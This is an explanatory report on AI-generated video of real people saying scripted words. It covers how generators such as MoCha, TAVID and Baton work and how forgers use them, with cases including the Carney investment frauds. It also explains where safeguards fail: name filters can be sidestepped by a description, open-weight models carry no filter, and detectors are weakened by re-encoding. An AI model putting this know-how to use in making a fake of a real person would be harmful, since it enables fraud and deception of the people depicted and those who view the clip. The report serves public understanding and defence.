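# Fabricated video of real people made from text scripts: misuse, safeguards and their limits

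## What these fabricated scenes are, and what it takes to make one

A deepfake is a picture, recording or video made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) that gives a believable but false impression of a person or event. Many deepfakes show real people saying things they never said. Until a few years ago, a forger had to alter existing footage of the person. Generators, which are AI models that produce video, sound or both from a written request (a prompt), can now make the whole scene, including the person, the voice, the room and the background noise.

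For example, someone types a script in which a mayor stands at a lectern in the town hall and says, "The tap water is not safe tonight." They name a real mayor or attach a photograph, and the generator returns ten seconds of video in which that mayor, clearly recognisable, speaks the line with lips and voice in sync. The mayor never stood there or said those words. In TechRadar's *‘I’ve seen AIs of me sitting with Obama’*, the actor George Clooney describes seeing clips like this, in which he sits with Barack Obama "talking about insane things that we never did".

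### The terms

The word "deepfake" dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user published fabricated sexual material made by face-swapping. In *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025) traced how that origin has influenced later research. They used a language model to extract and sort definitions from 826 peer-reviewed papers, and found definitions in 659 of them. In 95.3% of those 659, a deepfake meant replacing one person's identity with another's, as in a face swap. Only 5.9% covered wholly synthetic people, who have no real counterpart. A text prompt can now produce an invented scene around a real person, which fits neither description well.

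Defining deepfakes by their effect works better. In *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) call something a deepfake if AI materially helped to make it and it is plausible enough to create a credible false impression of "who did what, when, or where". Their scale of manipulation starts with harmless edits such as cropping and colour correction. It then moves to edits that change the impression of a real event, such as thinning out a crowd in a news photograph. It ends with face swaps, cloned voices and full text-to-video scenes, which can attribute invented words and deeds to a person. They say text-to-video extends the threat from tampering with evidence to fabricating the event.

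A person's likeness is their recognisable face, body or voice. The term is broadening because people also recognise one another by manner. *Talk Like You* (2026) describes a method that copies a person's speaking habits onto a generated face, and its developers hope to add eye movements and head pose.

Two kinds of generated speaker recur in the technical literature. A talking head is a generated or edited video of a speaking face, usually showing little more than head and shoulders. The method in *GaussianHeadTalk* (2025), for example, can render only the head. A talking character is one or more whole people speaking within a scene. *MoCha* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defined the task of generating talking characters for any framing from close-up to wide shot. The difference matters for deception because a talking head resembles a video call or a piece to camera, while a talking character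 can appear at a rally, in a hotel room or in conversation with someone else.

### Likeness, words and scene

Making such a clip requires a likeness, words and a scene, all of which used to depend on footage, performers or skill. In the usual workflow Gazis and colleagues describe, the maker gathers varied pictures of the target, locates and aligns the face in each, trains or adapts a model, keeps the frames consistent with one another, and blends the result into its background. *Iterative Text-based Editing of Talking-heads Using Neural Retargeting* (2020) describes an intermediate stage, in which only the words came from text. Its tool let an editor change what a speaker said by changing text, and a typical five-word edit took about 30 seconds to render. But the tool needed a few minutes of video of the speaker, so the person and the surroundings still came from a recording.

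Since then, users have become able to write the scene as text as well. When Google introduced its Veo 3 generator in May 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said users could describe the characters and environment and suggest the dialogue, according to Outlook Business' *Google Unveils Veo 3 at I/O 2025* (2025). An email to developers, Google's *Veo 3 is now available in the Gemini API*, includes a sample prompt in which two people stare at a drawing on a torchlit wall and a man murmurs a line, which is written in quotation marks inside the description. Making the scene requires no actors or physical set.

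Those Veo 3 clips lasted eight seconds. By November 2026 the usual length was 15 to 30 seconds and built-in sound was expected, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). *Nova IA do Google cria vídeos com quatro personagens falando* (Fraga, 2026) reported the same month that Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash could show four characters speaking with synchronised voices in a 15-second clip. Someone who can write a paragraph can therefore make a short fabricated conversation between several people.

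Likeness is the hardest of the three to specify in text. For a very famous person, a name may be enough, because generators' training data contains so many pictures of that person. The usual example is a clip from February 2026 in which the actors Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fight and argue about the Epstein files. The filmmaker Ruairí Robinson made it with Seedance 2.0, a generator from the Chinese company ByteDance. Deccan Herald's *ByteDance Seedance 2.0* said that the voice was perfectly lip-synced and that only a watermark showed the clip was fabricated. TheWrap's *ByteDance Is Hollywood’s Latest AI Boogeyman* reported that Robinson said he used a two-line prompt and that the clip drew 1.7 million views on X.

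That account may be incomplete. Aron Peterson, a software developer who has worked in visual effects, found green-screen footage on Seedance's own website of two stuntmen performing the same choreography, Kotaku (2026) reported. Peterson suspected that the generator had received that footage and pictures of the actors' faces along with the two lines of text. Kotaku dismissed the supposed leap in video generation as probably "snake oil". The matching choreography is good evidence that the clip was not made from two lines of text alone, but much weaker evidence about what generators can do. The multi-character, speaking clips of late 2026 have since made Kotaku's broader verdict out of date, though they do not show how often a name alone yields a convincing face.

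A name gives a generator almost no information about the face of someone who is not famous, so the maker has to add a reference image or voice sample for the output to resemble. According to its product page, ElevenLabs' *Creatify Aurora 2.0* can make a high-definition talking video of up to 59 seconds from a single photo and one audio clip. Gazis and colleagues point out that an attacker can typically draw on the target's public photographs, interviews and livestreams. Mayors have plenty of this material, as do most people with a social media account, so the remaining obstacle to imitating them is whatever check the generator's developer applies to an uploaded face or voice.

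### Deception, satire and consent

Few people would object to some uses of the same techniques. The dubbing company DittoDub, for instance, translates creators' own videos into 109 languages and tries to keep each speaker's timing, tone and humour, according to gen-ai.news' *DittoDub Launches New Native 6 AI Dubbing Model* (2026). The speakers never said those words in Portuguese or Korean, but they asked for the translation and stand behind it.

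The mayor's own office might have commissioned the clip described earlier, to warn residents in a language the mayor does not speak. A comedy programme might show it in a sketch about the water company, a television drama might use it with a notice in the credits, or an anonymous account might post it on a neighbourhood page. The file could be identical in all four cases, but they differ in whether the mayor agreed and whether viewers will take the clip for a real recording.

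Whether a person consented to a fabricated video is a separate question from whether it misleads viewers. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* lists both "nonconsensual use of likeness" and "misleading generations" among the new risks of its video generator. A caricature of a politician can be published without the politician's consent and fool nobody. Viewers can also be misled by a video that its subject fully approved. For example, the European Commission (2026) counts a realistic synthetic chief executive congratulating staff on the year's results as a deepfake, although the company would presumably have ordered it.

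The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines a deepfake as a picture, sound recording or video, made or altered by AI, that resembles an existing subject and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". In its July 2026 guidelines, the Commission divides this definition into four conditions, all of which a clip must meet: it must appreciably resemble something, that thing must exist, it must be a person, object, place, entity or event, and the clip must falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission interprets "existing" broadly, to include a realistic person who could plausibly exist. An invented newsreader therefore qualifies, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not.

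Most of the difficulty lies in deciding whether a clip falsely appears authentic. The Commission wants whoever publishes the clip to weigh how close the resemblance is, what message the clip carries, where it will appear and who is likely to see it. Photorealism counts towards the finding but does not decide it. If the foreseeable audience includes children or older people with little experience of AI, it may be enough that the clip would mislead them. Publishers do not have to consider strangers copying the clip to places beyond its foreseeable audience. This leaves a sizeable gap, because a sketch that misled nobody on a comedy programme can lose that context when someone reposts a twenty-second excerpt.

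Satire, art and fiction are still deepfakes in the Commission's scheme when they meet the four conditions. They qualify for lighter disclosure only if their nature is evident to viewers. The Commission considers signs such as irony or exaggeration, as well as where the clip was published. If a clip mixes information with creative play, the Commission treats it as informative. Real clips can be hard to classify. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted a generated video call in which Sam Altman, the head of rival company OpenAI, wears a furry suit. The clip was a joke that also promoted a Meta product, and it carried no clear disclosure, according to gen-ai.news' *Not even Sam Altman is safe from AI deepfakes on Instagram* (2026).

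The publisher's intention plays no part in the Commission's test, but Liu and colleagues would make it central. They propose that regulators focus on deceptive intent and actual harm, as fraud and defamation law does, and apply lighter transparency rules to openly disclosed uses. Their survey helps explain the proposal, since 94.7% of the papers with definitions discussed deceptive uses and 16.7% discussed non-deceptive ones. These figures measure what academics write about, not how people use the tools. An intent test is more lenient toward someone whose joke clip spreads out of context. But nobody can determine intent from a file alone, and a resident who stops drinking the water because of a joke has still been misled. The Commission's audience test avoids that problem but also covers many harmless clips. Under either approach, software that examines only the pixels cannot distinguish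 a comedy sketch from a hoax.

### Recall, false positives and open weights

Many safeguards are sorting tools, such as filters that try to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones and detectors that try to separate fake clips from genuine ones. Engineers describe the performance of both by their recall and false positive rate. Recall is the share of the items sought that the tool catches. A detector that flags 90 of 100 fake clips has a recall of 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless or genuine items that the tool wrongly flags. If the detector also flags 10 of 1,000 genuine clips, its false positive rate is 1%.

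Each number means little without the other, since a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. Even a detector that scores well on both can perform poorly when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform receives a million clips, of which 1,000 are fake, and runs the detector just described. It flags 900 of the fakes and 9,990 genuine clips, so only about one flagged clip in twelve is fake. A platform that removed every flagged clip would mostly remove real recordings.

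Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and run the model on their own equipment. If a developer blocks requests to imitate real people only with a filter on its website, a downloaded copy of the model will not block them. The best open-weight video generators used to lag well behind the commercial ones, which limited the damage. In the November 2026 rankings that gen-ai.news summarised, at least one had reached the top three for quality, judged by people who did not know which model had made which clip.

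### Where a safeguard can act

Gazis and colleagues argue against relying on any single tool and would spread the defence over creation, publishing, detection and incident response. One of their reasons is that making a fake takes fewer resources than thoroughly authenticating a recording, so a defence that begins only once the clip is circulating starts at a disadvantage.

The mayor's clip passes through five points where someone could intervene. When the clip is generated, the company that runs the generator can refuse a prompt that names a real person, block an uploaded face, or require consent capture, a recording in which a person proves their identity and permits use of their likeness. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) describes one form of consent capture, in an app the company has since withdrawn.

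If the clip does get made, the company can mark it with a watermark, which is a signal in the picture or sound that identifies its origin, or with a signed record attached to the file that describes how the clip was made. The European Commission states that the marking duty concerns the artificial origin of content, not the identity of its creator. A marked clip of the mayor could therefore be traced to a generator, but the mark would not show who typed the prompt or whether the mayor had agreed.

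During distribution, a platform can look for the marks that generators add to video. If a file has none, the platform can run a forensic detector, a program that estimates from the clip alone whether it is synthetic. The detector's result depends heavily on how the file has been processed, because platforms compress and re-encode video, which alters the signals a detector relies on. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve the generators' marks.

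A machine-readable mark does not help a person scrolling on a phone, so the Commission requires those who publish deepfakes professionally to add a label that people can see or hear without special tools. Even so, the resident on the neighbourhood page may not notice the label or understand it.

Legal action comes last, usually after the clip has had its effect. The mayor may be able to have it taken down or claim damages, and a regulator may penalise a company that failed to mark or label it. A label does not make an unlawful clip lawful. Under the Commission's guidelines, that still depends on the other laws that apply, such as criminal or copyright law.

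## How a generator turns a script into a person speaking

To make a mayor appear to say "The tap water is not safe tonight", software has to work out how long each sound lasts, how the mouth moves during it, and what the rest of the face, the body and the room do meanwhile. In 2019 researchers did this by rearranging recordings of the speaker. Other systems animate a face to match a soundtrack, and current generators can produce the whole scene along with its sound.

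### Editing a recording through its transcript

*Text-based Editing of Talking-head Video* (Fried, Tewari and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that lets an editor change the transcript of a recording and get back a video in which the speaker says the new words. The tool first matches the transcript to the recording, phoneme by phoneme. A phoneme is a unit of sound that distinguishes one word from another, such as the "f" in "fox". To build a new word, it searches the recording for moments when the speaker's mouth moved in the right way.

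Those moments do not have to contain the same sounds, because many phonemes look alike on the lips. Phonemes that look alike, such as "m", "p" and "b", which all close the mouth, form a group called a viseme. In one example the editor replaces "spider" with "fox", and the tool assembles the new word from "viper" and "ox", since "v" and "f" belong to the same viseme. The search gives each candidate a mismatch score. An identical phoneme adds nothing to the score, and a different phoneme from the same viseme adds half as much as a complete mismatch. Long mismatches add more than short ones because viewers are more likely to notice them. The search also penalizes short fragments, since each join can cause a visible fault.

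Pasting the chosen frames together would make the head jump, because the speaker sat differently at each moment. The tool therefore fits a 3D face model to every frame, which reduces the face to 257 numbers for head position, shape, skin, lighting and expression. It takes only the expression from the fragments and smooths it over 67 milliseconds around each join. Head position and background come from the footage around the edit. The tool then draws a new lower face that looks like crude computer graphics, and a neural network turns it into a realistic picture. The result is silent, so the editor has to add a voice from a speech synthesiser or a performer.

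The method needed about an hour of footage of the speaker to produce good results. Each neural network worked for only one person and took 42 hours to train, and finding the fragments for an edit took between ten minutes and two hours. Fried and colleagues recorded three of their four test videos themselves. The fourth was a 90-minute interview from YouTube, and the method worked well on it even though the automatic transcript had many errors. So in 2019 the method could already use footage that the speaker had not recorded for it.

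Fried and colleagues tested the results by showing clips to 138 people and asking whether they agreed with the statement "This video clip looks real to me". Participants agreed for 59.6% of the edited clips, compared with 80.6% and 82.2% for two sets of genuine clips. The genuine clips probably scored below 100% because participants knew the study was about video editing. Known weaknesses of the edited clips included blinks and gestures that did not fit the new words, and faults wherever a hand passed in front of the mouth.

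*Iterative Text-based Editing of Talking-heads Using Neural Retargeting* describes a successor tool that needed only two to three minutes of footage of the target. Its developers recorded a different actor speaking for an hour and trained a network to transfer that actor's mouth movements to the target's face. Viewers rated 56.2% of sentence-long edits and 64.9% of phrase-long edits as real, so using less footage reduced realism only a little. Like its predecessor, the tool redrew only the lower face.

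### Driving a face from sound

In another approach, a text-to-speech program first converts the script to speech, and a second model then animates a picture or video of a person to match the sound. Because the two programs are separate, a maker can replace either one, for example by using a cloned voice instead of a stock one.

Early versions of this chain lost accuracy when the face model worked from synthetic speech. *Text-Driven Talking Face Synthesis by Reprogramming Audio-Driven Models* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured the loss on clips from BBC television using a lip-sync score, which a separate network calculates by comparing mouth and sound. Higher is better, though scores from different test sets are not comparable. A popular face model called Wav2Lip scored 9.56 with real speech and 7.43 with synthetic speech. Choi and colleagues attributed the drop to differences between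 the synthetic speech and the real speech on which the face model had trained. To bypass the synthetic speech, they added a small network that converted the script directly into the internal signals Wav2Lip would have computed from real speech, including an estimate of how long each phoneme should last. The score rose to 8.76.

By the end of 2025 the problem had almost disappeared. In *TAVID*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of comparison with newer face models on 20 clips. Hallo2 scored 7.82 with recorded speech and 7.70 with synthetic speech, while SadTalker did slightly better with synthetic speech. Kim and colleagues describe the chained systems as consistently worse, but the differences in their results are small and some favor synthetic speech. For a single face speaking to the camera, chaining two ordinary programs works nearly as well as using a real recording.

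The rest of the face is harder to animate than the lips, because sound gives much less information about a nod or a raised eyebrow. *MoDA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing methods still have difficulty producing varied expressions and natural head movements. *MEMO* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also describes the difficulty of keeping the person's identity consistent over a long clip.

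### Generating the whole scene

MoCha, the talking-character system from Wei and colleagues, generates video from a recording of speech and a text description of the characters, setting, action and framing. It uses no photograph or footage of the speaker. Someone has to speak the script or synthesise it first, and MoCha then generates a scene to match the recording.

The system is a diffusion model, which means that it learns to turn random noise into video. A separate network first compresses each training clip in space and time. MoCha handles the compressed clip as a sequence of tokens, each of which is a list of numbers describing one patch of the picture over a few consecutive frames. During training, the system mixes the compressed clip x₁ with random noise ε:

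x_t = (1 − t)ε + t·x₁

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the clean clip. The model receives the mixture, the text and the speech, and learns to predict x₁ − ε, the direction from the noise to the clip. To generate a new video, it starts from noise and repeatedly takes a small step in the predicted direction. Since each training clip came with its own description and usually its own speech, the steps lead to a video that fits both the text and the speech.

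Attention is a calculation that gives each token a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. MoCha's video tokens first attend to one another, which keeps faces and surroundings consistent across the clip. They then attend to the text and finally to the speech, which another network has converted into audio tokens, one for each frame of the final video.

The speech step needs a restriction. Because MoCha generates all the frames at once, a video token with access to the entire recording could shape the mouth for a syllable spoken seconds earlier or later. Older systems that worked frame by frame avoided this by giving each frame only its own piece of audio. That solution does not carry over directly, because one of MoCha's compressed frames stands for several real ones. Wei and colleagues instead let each video token attend only to a short window of audio. If the compression ratio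 is r and the recording has T audio tokens, the tokens in compressed frame number i can attend to audio token j only if:

max(1, (i − 1)r − 1) ≤ j ≤ min(T, ir + 1)

Wei and colleagues describe this window as r + 2 audio tokens, one for each real frame covered and one extra on either side so that neighbouring mouth shapes join smoothly. The printed formula includes one more token at the start, which adds only a twenty-fourth of a second of sound. A lower limit of (i − 1)r would match their account. The text has no such window because body movements follow the written description over a longer stretch, while lip movements depend on the last one or two phonemes.

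Suppose the mayor's line, read slowly, lasts five seconds. At MoCha's 24 frames a second, it takes up 120 frames. MoCha makes clips of 128 frames, or 5.3 seconds, so the clip ends with a third of a second of silence. Wei and colleagues say modern generators typically use a compression ratio of 4 or 8. A ratio of 4 would turn the 128 frames into 32 compressed frames, each covering a sixth of a second. The recording becomes 128 audio tokens.

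Compressed frame 10 covers full frames 37 to 40, about a second and a half into the clip. Its tokens can attend to audio tokens 36 to 41, which hold a quarter of a second of sound. If the mayor is beginning the word "water" at that moment, the mouth takes its shape from that sound rather than from "safe" two seconds later. The generator removes the noise from all 32 compressed frames together, and a decoder expands them into 128 full frames that play alongside the recording.

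When Wei and colleagues removed the window, MoCha's lip-sync score fell from 6.04 to 5.10. They had about 300 hours of video with clean, labelled speech, or roughly 500,000 clips, and around 100 million clips with only a text description. They trained first on the text-only clips, then on a mixture of 80% speech-labelled and 20% text-only clips, with zeros in place of the missing speech. They used close-ups before wider shots because speech determines most of what happens in close-ups. When they left the text-only clips out of the mixture, the lip-sync score dropped to 5.66.

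MoCha handles conversations with a fixed prompt format. The prompt states the number of shots, describes each character once, and gives each a tag such as Person1 or Person2. After that it refers to characters only by their tags, which avoids ambiguity about which "girl in a green shirt" is speaking. The system assumes that one person speaks at a time, and it changes shots when the voice in the recording changes. Someone fabricating a video of the mayor could therefore show the mayor answering a reporter's questions.

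To measure quality, Wei and colleagues released MoChaBench, a benchmark of 150 text prompts, each paired with a speech recording. The prompts describe close-ups and medium shots of people doing things such as chopping vegetables. Five people rated each system's output for each pair on scales from 1 to 4, where 4 meant flawless or indistinguishable from a real film.

| Measure | MoCha | Hallo3 | SadTalker | AniPortrait |
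|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lip sync | 3.85 | 2.45 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| Facial expression | 3.82 | 2.25 | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Body movement | 3.82 | 2.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Match to the text | 3.85 | 2.35 | not rated | not rated |
| Visual quality | 3.72 | 2.36 | 2.95 | 1.45 |

MoCha's scores are close to the maximum, but the comparison favored it. The other systems animate a still picture, so Wei and colleagues gave each one the first frame of MoCha's video, cropped to the head where necessary. SadTalker and AniPortrait move only the head, so they were bound to score badly on body movement. The reported lead of 1.36 points in visual quality is over Hallo3, while the lead over SadTalker, the closest rival on that measure, was 0.77. Raters saw no genuine footage, so nobody knows how far below 4 a real clip would have scored. The ratings are good evidence that a description and a recording are enough to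 make a coherent scene, but they do not establish that viewers would take the scene for real.

### Picture and sound from one request

Generators such as Google's Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2 also create the voice. Neither company has published its design in as much detail as academic papers do, but two research systems illustrate how a generator can produce video and voice together.

TAVID, from Kim and colleagues, turns a written dialogue and reference images of the speakers into speech and video that shows only their faces. It first converts the dialogue into two parallel streams of tokens, one for each participant, that encode their words and intonation. It generates both the faces and the speech from these streams, so the mouth and the voice follow the same timing. The streams also specify when the listener is silent, and the system animates the listener's reactions. Twenty people rated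 its turn-taking at 3.84 out of 5, compared with 2.33 for an earlier system that worked from recorded audio.

Full scenes with sound are harder to coordinate. *Baton* (Tu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator with one branch that turns noise into picture and another that turns noise into sound. In most open systems, both branches receive the same general summary of the prompt. Tu and colleagues argue that the branches interpret this summary separately and their outputs diverge, which produces distorted bodies and speech that does not fit the action.

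Baton plans the picture and sound before generating any video. From the prompt, a language model predicts a set of tokens for six key frames in every second of video, and another set for each second of sound. The planner then exchanges information between the two sets so that the planned picture and sound influence each other. As the generator removes noise, it uses the plan to guide each part of the clip, giving more weight to the entries closest to that part in time and position. Distant entries still have some influence, whereas MoCha's window cuts off distant sounds completely.

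Tu and colleagues tested the planner on 100 demanding prompts with several speakers or a sequence of actions. They measured errors using software that separates the voices and transcribes them. The planner cut the word error rate from 0.62, or roughly 62 errors per 100 words of script, to 0.14. Having a large language model rewrite the prompt in more detail only lowered the rate to 0.56, so the gain came from the plan and not from a fuller description.

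### What current systems still get wrong

Baton's tests also covered four commercial generators on the same 100 prompts. Their word error rates ranged from 0.11 for ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 to 0.19 for Alibaba's Wan 2.7, with Veo 3.1 at 0.14. Some of these errors may come from the transcription software. Even so, a generator that gets about one word in seven wrong could easily spoil the mayor's seven-word line, and if it drops the word "not", the warning becomes a reassurance. A forger can discard a bad clip and generate another, so the error rate affects the cost of a fake more than its quality.

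The generators also make mistakes about who does what. In one scene that Tu and colleagues describe, Veo 3.1 produced the wrong number of people, Kling 3.0 and Wan 2.7 put the person pouring a drink in the wrong place, and Seedance 2.0 introduced the characters in the wrong order. Open systems had cruder faults. Two of them distorted bodies, and two others let a basketball change colour or vanish. Baton itself blurs faces that are small in the frame, because compression leaves too few tokens to describe them.

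Most of these faults occur in crowded or eventful scenes. A waist-up shot of one person at a lectern avoids nearly all of them, and it is also the scene a forger is most likely to want. Tu and colleagues ran their comparison in spring 2026, and the four-speaker clips from that November came from newer models, so the list of faults is already becoming outdated.

### How a real person's likeness gets in

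The process doesn't require a real person as its subject. MoCha, for example, generates its characters from a description. To produce a real person's likeness, the maker adds something that ties the output to that person, and which safeguards can work depends on what they add.

A famous name in a prompt produces that person's likeness only if the model has learned to link the name to a face. It can learn this from training clips whose captions name the people shown, just as it learns from captions what "dribbling" looks like. The developer can prevent the link by removing names from the captions or removing footage of particular people. The captions on MoCha's speech clips focus on appearance, position, emotion and body language, and a model can learn from such descriptions without any names. After training, the developer can refuse prompts that contain a name, but this is a weaker barrier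 because a model that has learned a famous face may reproduce it from a description that omits the name.

A maker can supply the face directly by uploading a reference image. In TAVID, a face-recognition network converts the image into numbers that represent the person's identity. Another network supplies finer visual detail, and both guide the generator as it removes noise. Because the maker has to upload the image, a service can compare the face with a list of protected people or require consent capture. The check has to consider whose face it is rather than whether the photograph is genuine, because image-driven systems also accept synthetic pictures. In MoCha's tests, the competing systems animated frames that MoCha had generated.

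A maker who has a voice sample can make a system sound like a particular person, but without one, a joint generator has to invent a voice. Kim and colleagues had TAVID predict each speaker's voice from a picture of the face. Its voices scored 0.38 for similarity to the real ones, compared with about 0.66 for systems given a sample of the speaker's voice. Yet listeners thought TAVID's voices suited the faces better than those from the systems given samples. A fake mayor with an invented voice could therefore convince residents who have never heard the mayor speak, though the mayor's colleagues would be more likely to notice. A control on voice samples would not stop such a clip, because there is no sample to check.

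When a system takes speech as an input, as MoCha does, the company that generates the video may have no connection to the one that cloned the voice. The video company receives a finished recording and cannot tell from its own records whether the speaker agreed. The recording may even be genuine. Someone could take a remark that the mayor really made in private and set it in a fabricated press conference, and a tool that detects synthetic speech would not flag the audio.

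A maker can also train a model further on clips of one person, until it reproduces that person without a name, photograph or sample in the request. Fried and colleagues' tool already worked this way, with a new network for each speaker. Today's makers can start from a model that someone else has trained. Kim and colleagues began with the published parameters of Hallo2, retrained only parts of its video system, and used eight workstation graphics cards. They were teaching it to hold a conversation, not to imitate anyone, but the same general technique can teach a model a particular person's face.

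A company that runs this further training on its own service can inspect the clips and ask for the person's consent. When someone instead trains a downloaded open-weight model, the developer sees neither the clips nor the requests that follow, so it can act only before release, by deciding what the model learns and whether to publish the parameters.

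## How fabricated clips of real people have been used

Documented clips have been used for fraud, political deception, false endorsement, harassment, and jokes or promotion without the person's consent. These uses overlap, since a fraudster usually fakes an endorsement to take someone's money.

### Investment fraud in Mark Carney's name

In July 2025 Judy Skene, an 86-year-old retired pharmacist in Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, saw a Facebook advertisement in which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, appeared to promote a cryptocurrency platform. She understood from it that the Bank of Canada would back a $350 investment (sums in the Canadian cases are in Canadian dollars). According to *Incident 1532* (2026) in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, SooToday and other local news sites first reported the case in early June 2026. Foran (2026) covered it for CTV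 News three weeks later in *Ontario senior bilked out of $900K after falling victim to crypto scam*.

Skene paid the $350, and someone phoned to say it had already tripled. Callers promised her $40,000 a month and warned her not to tell her friends, who they said would be angry that she was making so much, according to Money.ca's *‘The world ended for me’*. Over several months she cashed in a $650,000 retirement fund, mortgaged her condominium and took a $35,000 advance on a credit card. A fake account showed her money almost doubling. After her final payment the callers disappeared. CTV News put the mortgage at $300,000 and Money.ca at $350,000. With either figure, the total is about a million dollars, a little more than the $900,000 loss CTV News reported.

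Deborah Friesen of Acton, Ontario, was watching craft videos in 2025 when a similar advertisement appeared. "It looked exactly like Mark Carney, it was Mark Carney," she said in CP24's *‘I couldn’t stop crying’* (2026). She lost $13,000. A man later began phoning her for about an hour every day, at first without asking for money, and after some months she lost another $70,000. In August 2026 the two cases led Ontario minister Stephen Crawford to ask the federal government for an "all-out ban" on deepfakes, according to Fox's *Ontario cabinet minister calls for ‘all-out ban on AI deepfakes and impersonations’* (2026).

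In both cases the video attracted the victim, and people on the telephone took most of the money. Skene risked only $350 because of the advertisement itself. The scripts suit that purpose because they promise large returns for a small payment. In another clip that CTV News found, the false Carney offers viewers $35,000 a month and says he turned $350 into $70,000 in two months.

Some versions imitate a news broadcast. BrokersView's *Canadian Senior Loses Savings to AI-Generated Deepfake Scam, Highlighting Expanding Fraud Problem* reports that Lynn Phaneuf, a 70-year-old retired teacher in Saskatchewan, saw a fake CBC News segment on his television with deepfakes of Carney and the presenter Rosemary Barton. He thought it was genuine and invested.

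The advertisements were circulating widely before Skene saw hers. During the spring 2025 election campaign, Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues (2025), in *Social media platforms host and profit from scams using AI*, found more than 40 Facebook pages that impersonated news outlets to promote fraudulent investments. The ads used seven deepfake videos of Carney, most of which mimicked a CBC or CTV broadcast. As in Skene's case, the pitch claimed government backing and the opening payment was usually about $350. These similarities suggest a shared template, though nobody has shown that the same people were behind both.

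Several pages advertised shoes alongside the fake news, probably to pass as ordinary shops and avoid removal. By 16 April Meta, which owns Facebook, had disabled only about 40% of the pages that Lavigne and colleagues had identified, and new ones appeared daily. One French-language ad with a fake Carney cost between US$300 and US$399 and appeared on screens 5,000 to 6,000 times. Lavigne and colleagues roughly estimated that a popular English-language ad from another page had 100,000 views.

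### Politics

On the eve of Canada's election on 28 April 2025, a TikTok account posted a clip in which Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that the government would soon phase out older vehicles. The maker had taken real footage of his 27 March address on American tariffs and replaced the sound with a cloned voice. DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025) reports that the post carried TikTok's AI tag and that its caption and a watermark named the voice tool, Fish Audio. The same account had posted obvious parodies, but this clip imitated an official announcement and exaggerated a real policy on zero-emission cars.

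The clip had more than two million views on TikTok before it was removed, and some commenters believed it was real. After the election it spread to X, where DFRLab, a research group that studies online disinformation, found eighteen posts sharing it. Two of them, both from 4 May, reached about 2.4 million and 1.5 million views. Users often attached corrections to the X posts, but X put its own "manipulated media" label on only one of the two most-viewed posts.

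Campaigns also use AI openly. Before the 2026 American midterm elections, political groups bought millions of dollars' worth of AI-generated advertising to attack their opponents, according to Punto Informatico's *Alexandr Wang di Meta pubblica un deepfake di Sam Altman*. That sum covers all kinds of AI advertising, so the figure can't be used to work out how many of the ads showed opponents saying things they never said.

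### Endorsements, promotion and jokes

Fraudsters impersonate entertainers as well as politicians. Blockport's *Guelph woman loses $14,000 to AI MrBeast crypto scam* describes a woman in Ontario who answered a social media advertisement that used a deepfake of the YouTuber MrBeast, and paid a $250 fee to join. She then took a call from someone with a cloned voice and a convincing video likeness, who told her to deposit $5,000 in cryptocurrency. She eventually lost $14,000. The fraudsters appear to have used the fake MrBeast on the call as well as in the advertisement.

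Companies can also use a person's likeness to promote a product. In early November 2026, Meta's Alexandr Wang posted a clip on Instagram of Sam Altman in a furry suit that promoted Muse, Meta's AI agent for consumers. The clip shows Altman on a call with Wang, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Muse's mascot, Jolly. Altman's suit and face paint make him look like Jolly. Wang captioned the clip "When the homies meet about openai product strategy".

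Punto Informatico, drawing on reporting by The Verge, states that the post does have an AI label, contrary to the account in gen-ai.news. Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton pointed to that label and argued that Altman had already made his face available for generated content, as he did when OpenAI launched its Sora app. OpenAI did not answer requests for comment.

Clayton's argument about consent is weak. Altman did let Sora's users generate him, and they did so extensively. But he gave that permission inside his own company's app, and it is hard to read it as permission for a competitor to use his face in an advertisement. The label doesn't address consent. It tells viewers that the call never happened, which most would have guessed from the suit. Wang had made fun of Altman before. NDTV's *Meta AI Boss Posts Edited Altman-Dario Pic With PM Modi* (2026) reported that in September he posted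 and then deleted a photograph edited so that the mascot held hands with both Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

### Private people

In the fraud reports, private people are mostly imitated by voice. *Ontario man loses $6,000 after falling victim to an emergency scam* (Foran, 2026) describes a father who took a call from someone who sounded exactly like his son. *‘It sounded like my brother’* (Foran, 2026) describes a woman who lost more than $12,000 to a caller she mistook for her brother. Both frauds targeted a relative of the person imitated, and neither involved video.

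Harassment of private people mostly involves sexual imagery, which seldom includes invented speech. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, recorded 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and more than 3,400 in 2025, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Face Is Not Yours* (2026). Classmates make some of this material from ordinary photographs of one another. Celebrities are also targets. 404 Media's *Instagram AI Influencers Are Defaming Celebrities With Sex Scandals* found accounts that posted fake pictures of celebrities in bed with invented influencers, without disclosing that the pictures were fake, to draw customers to an adult site.

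A clip that makes a private person appear to say something they never said, such as a teacher insulting a pupil, may cause harm even if only a few dozen people see it. If it spreads through a school's group chats, journalists and fact-checkers may never see it.

### How common the clips are

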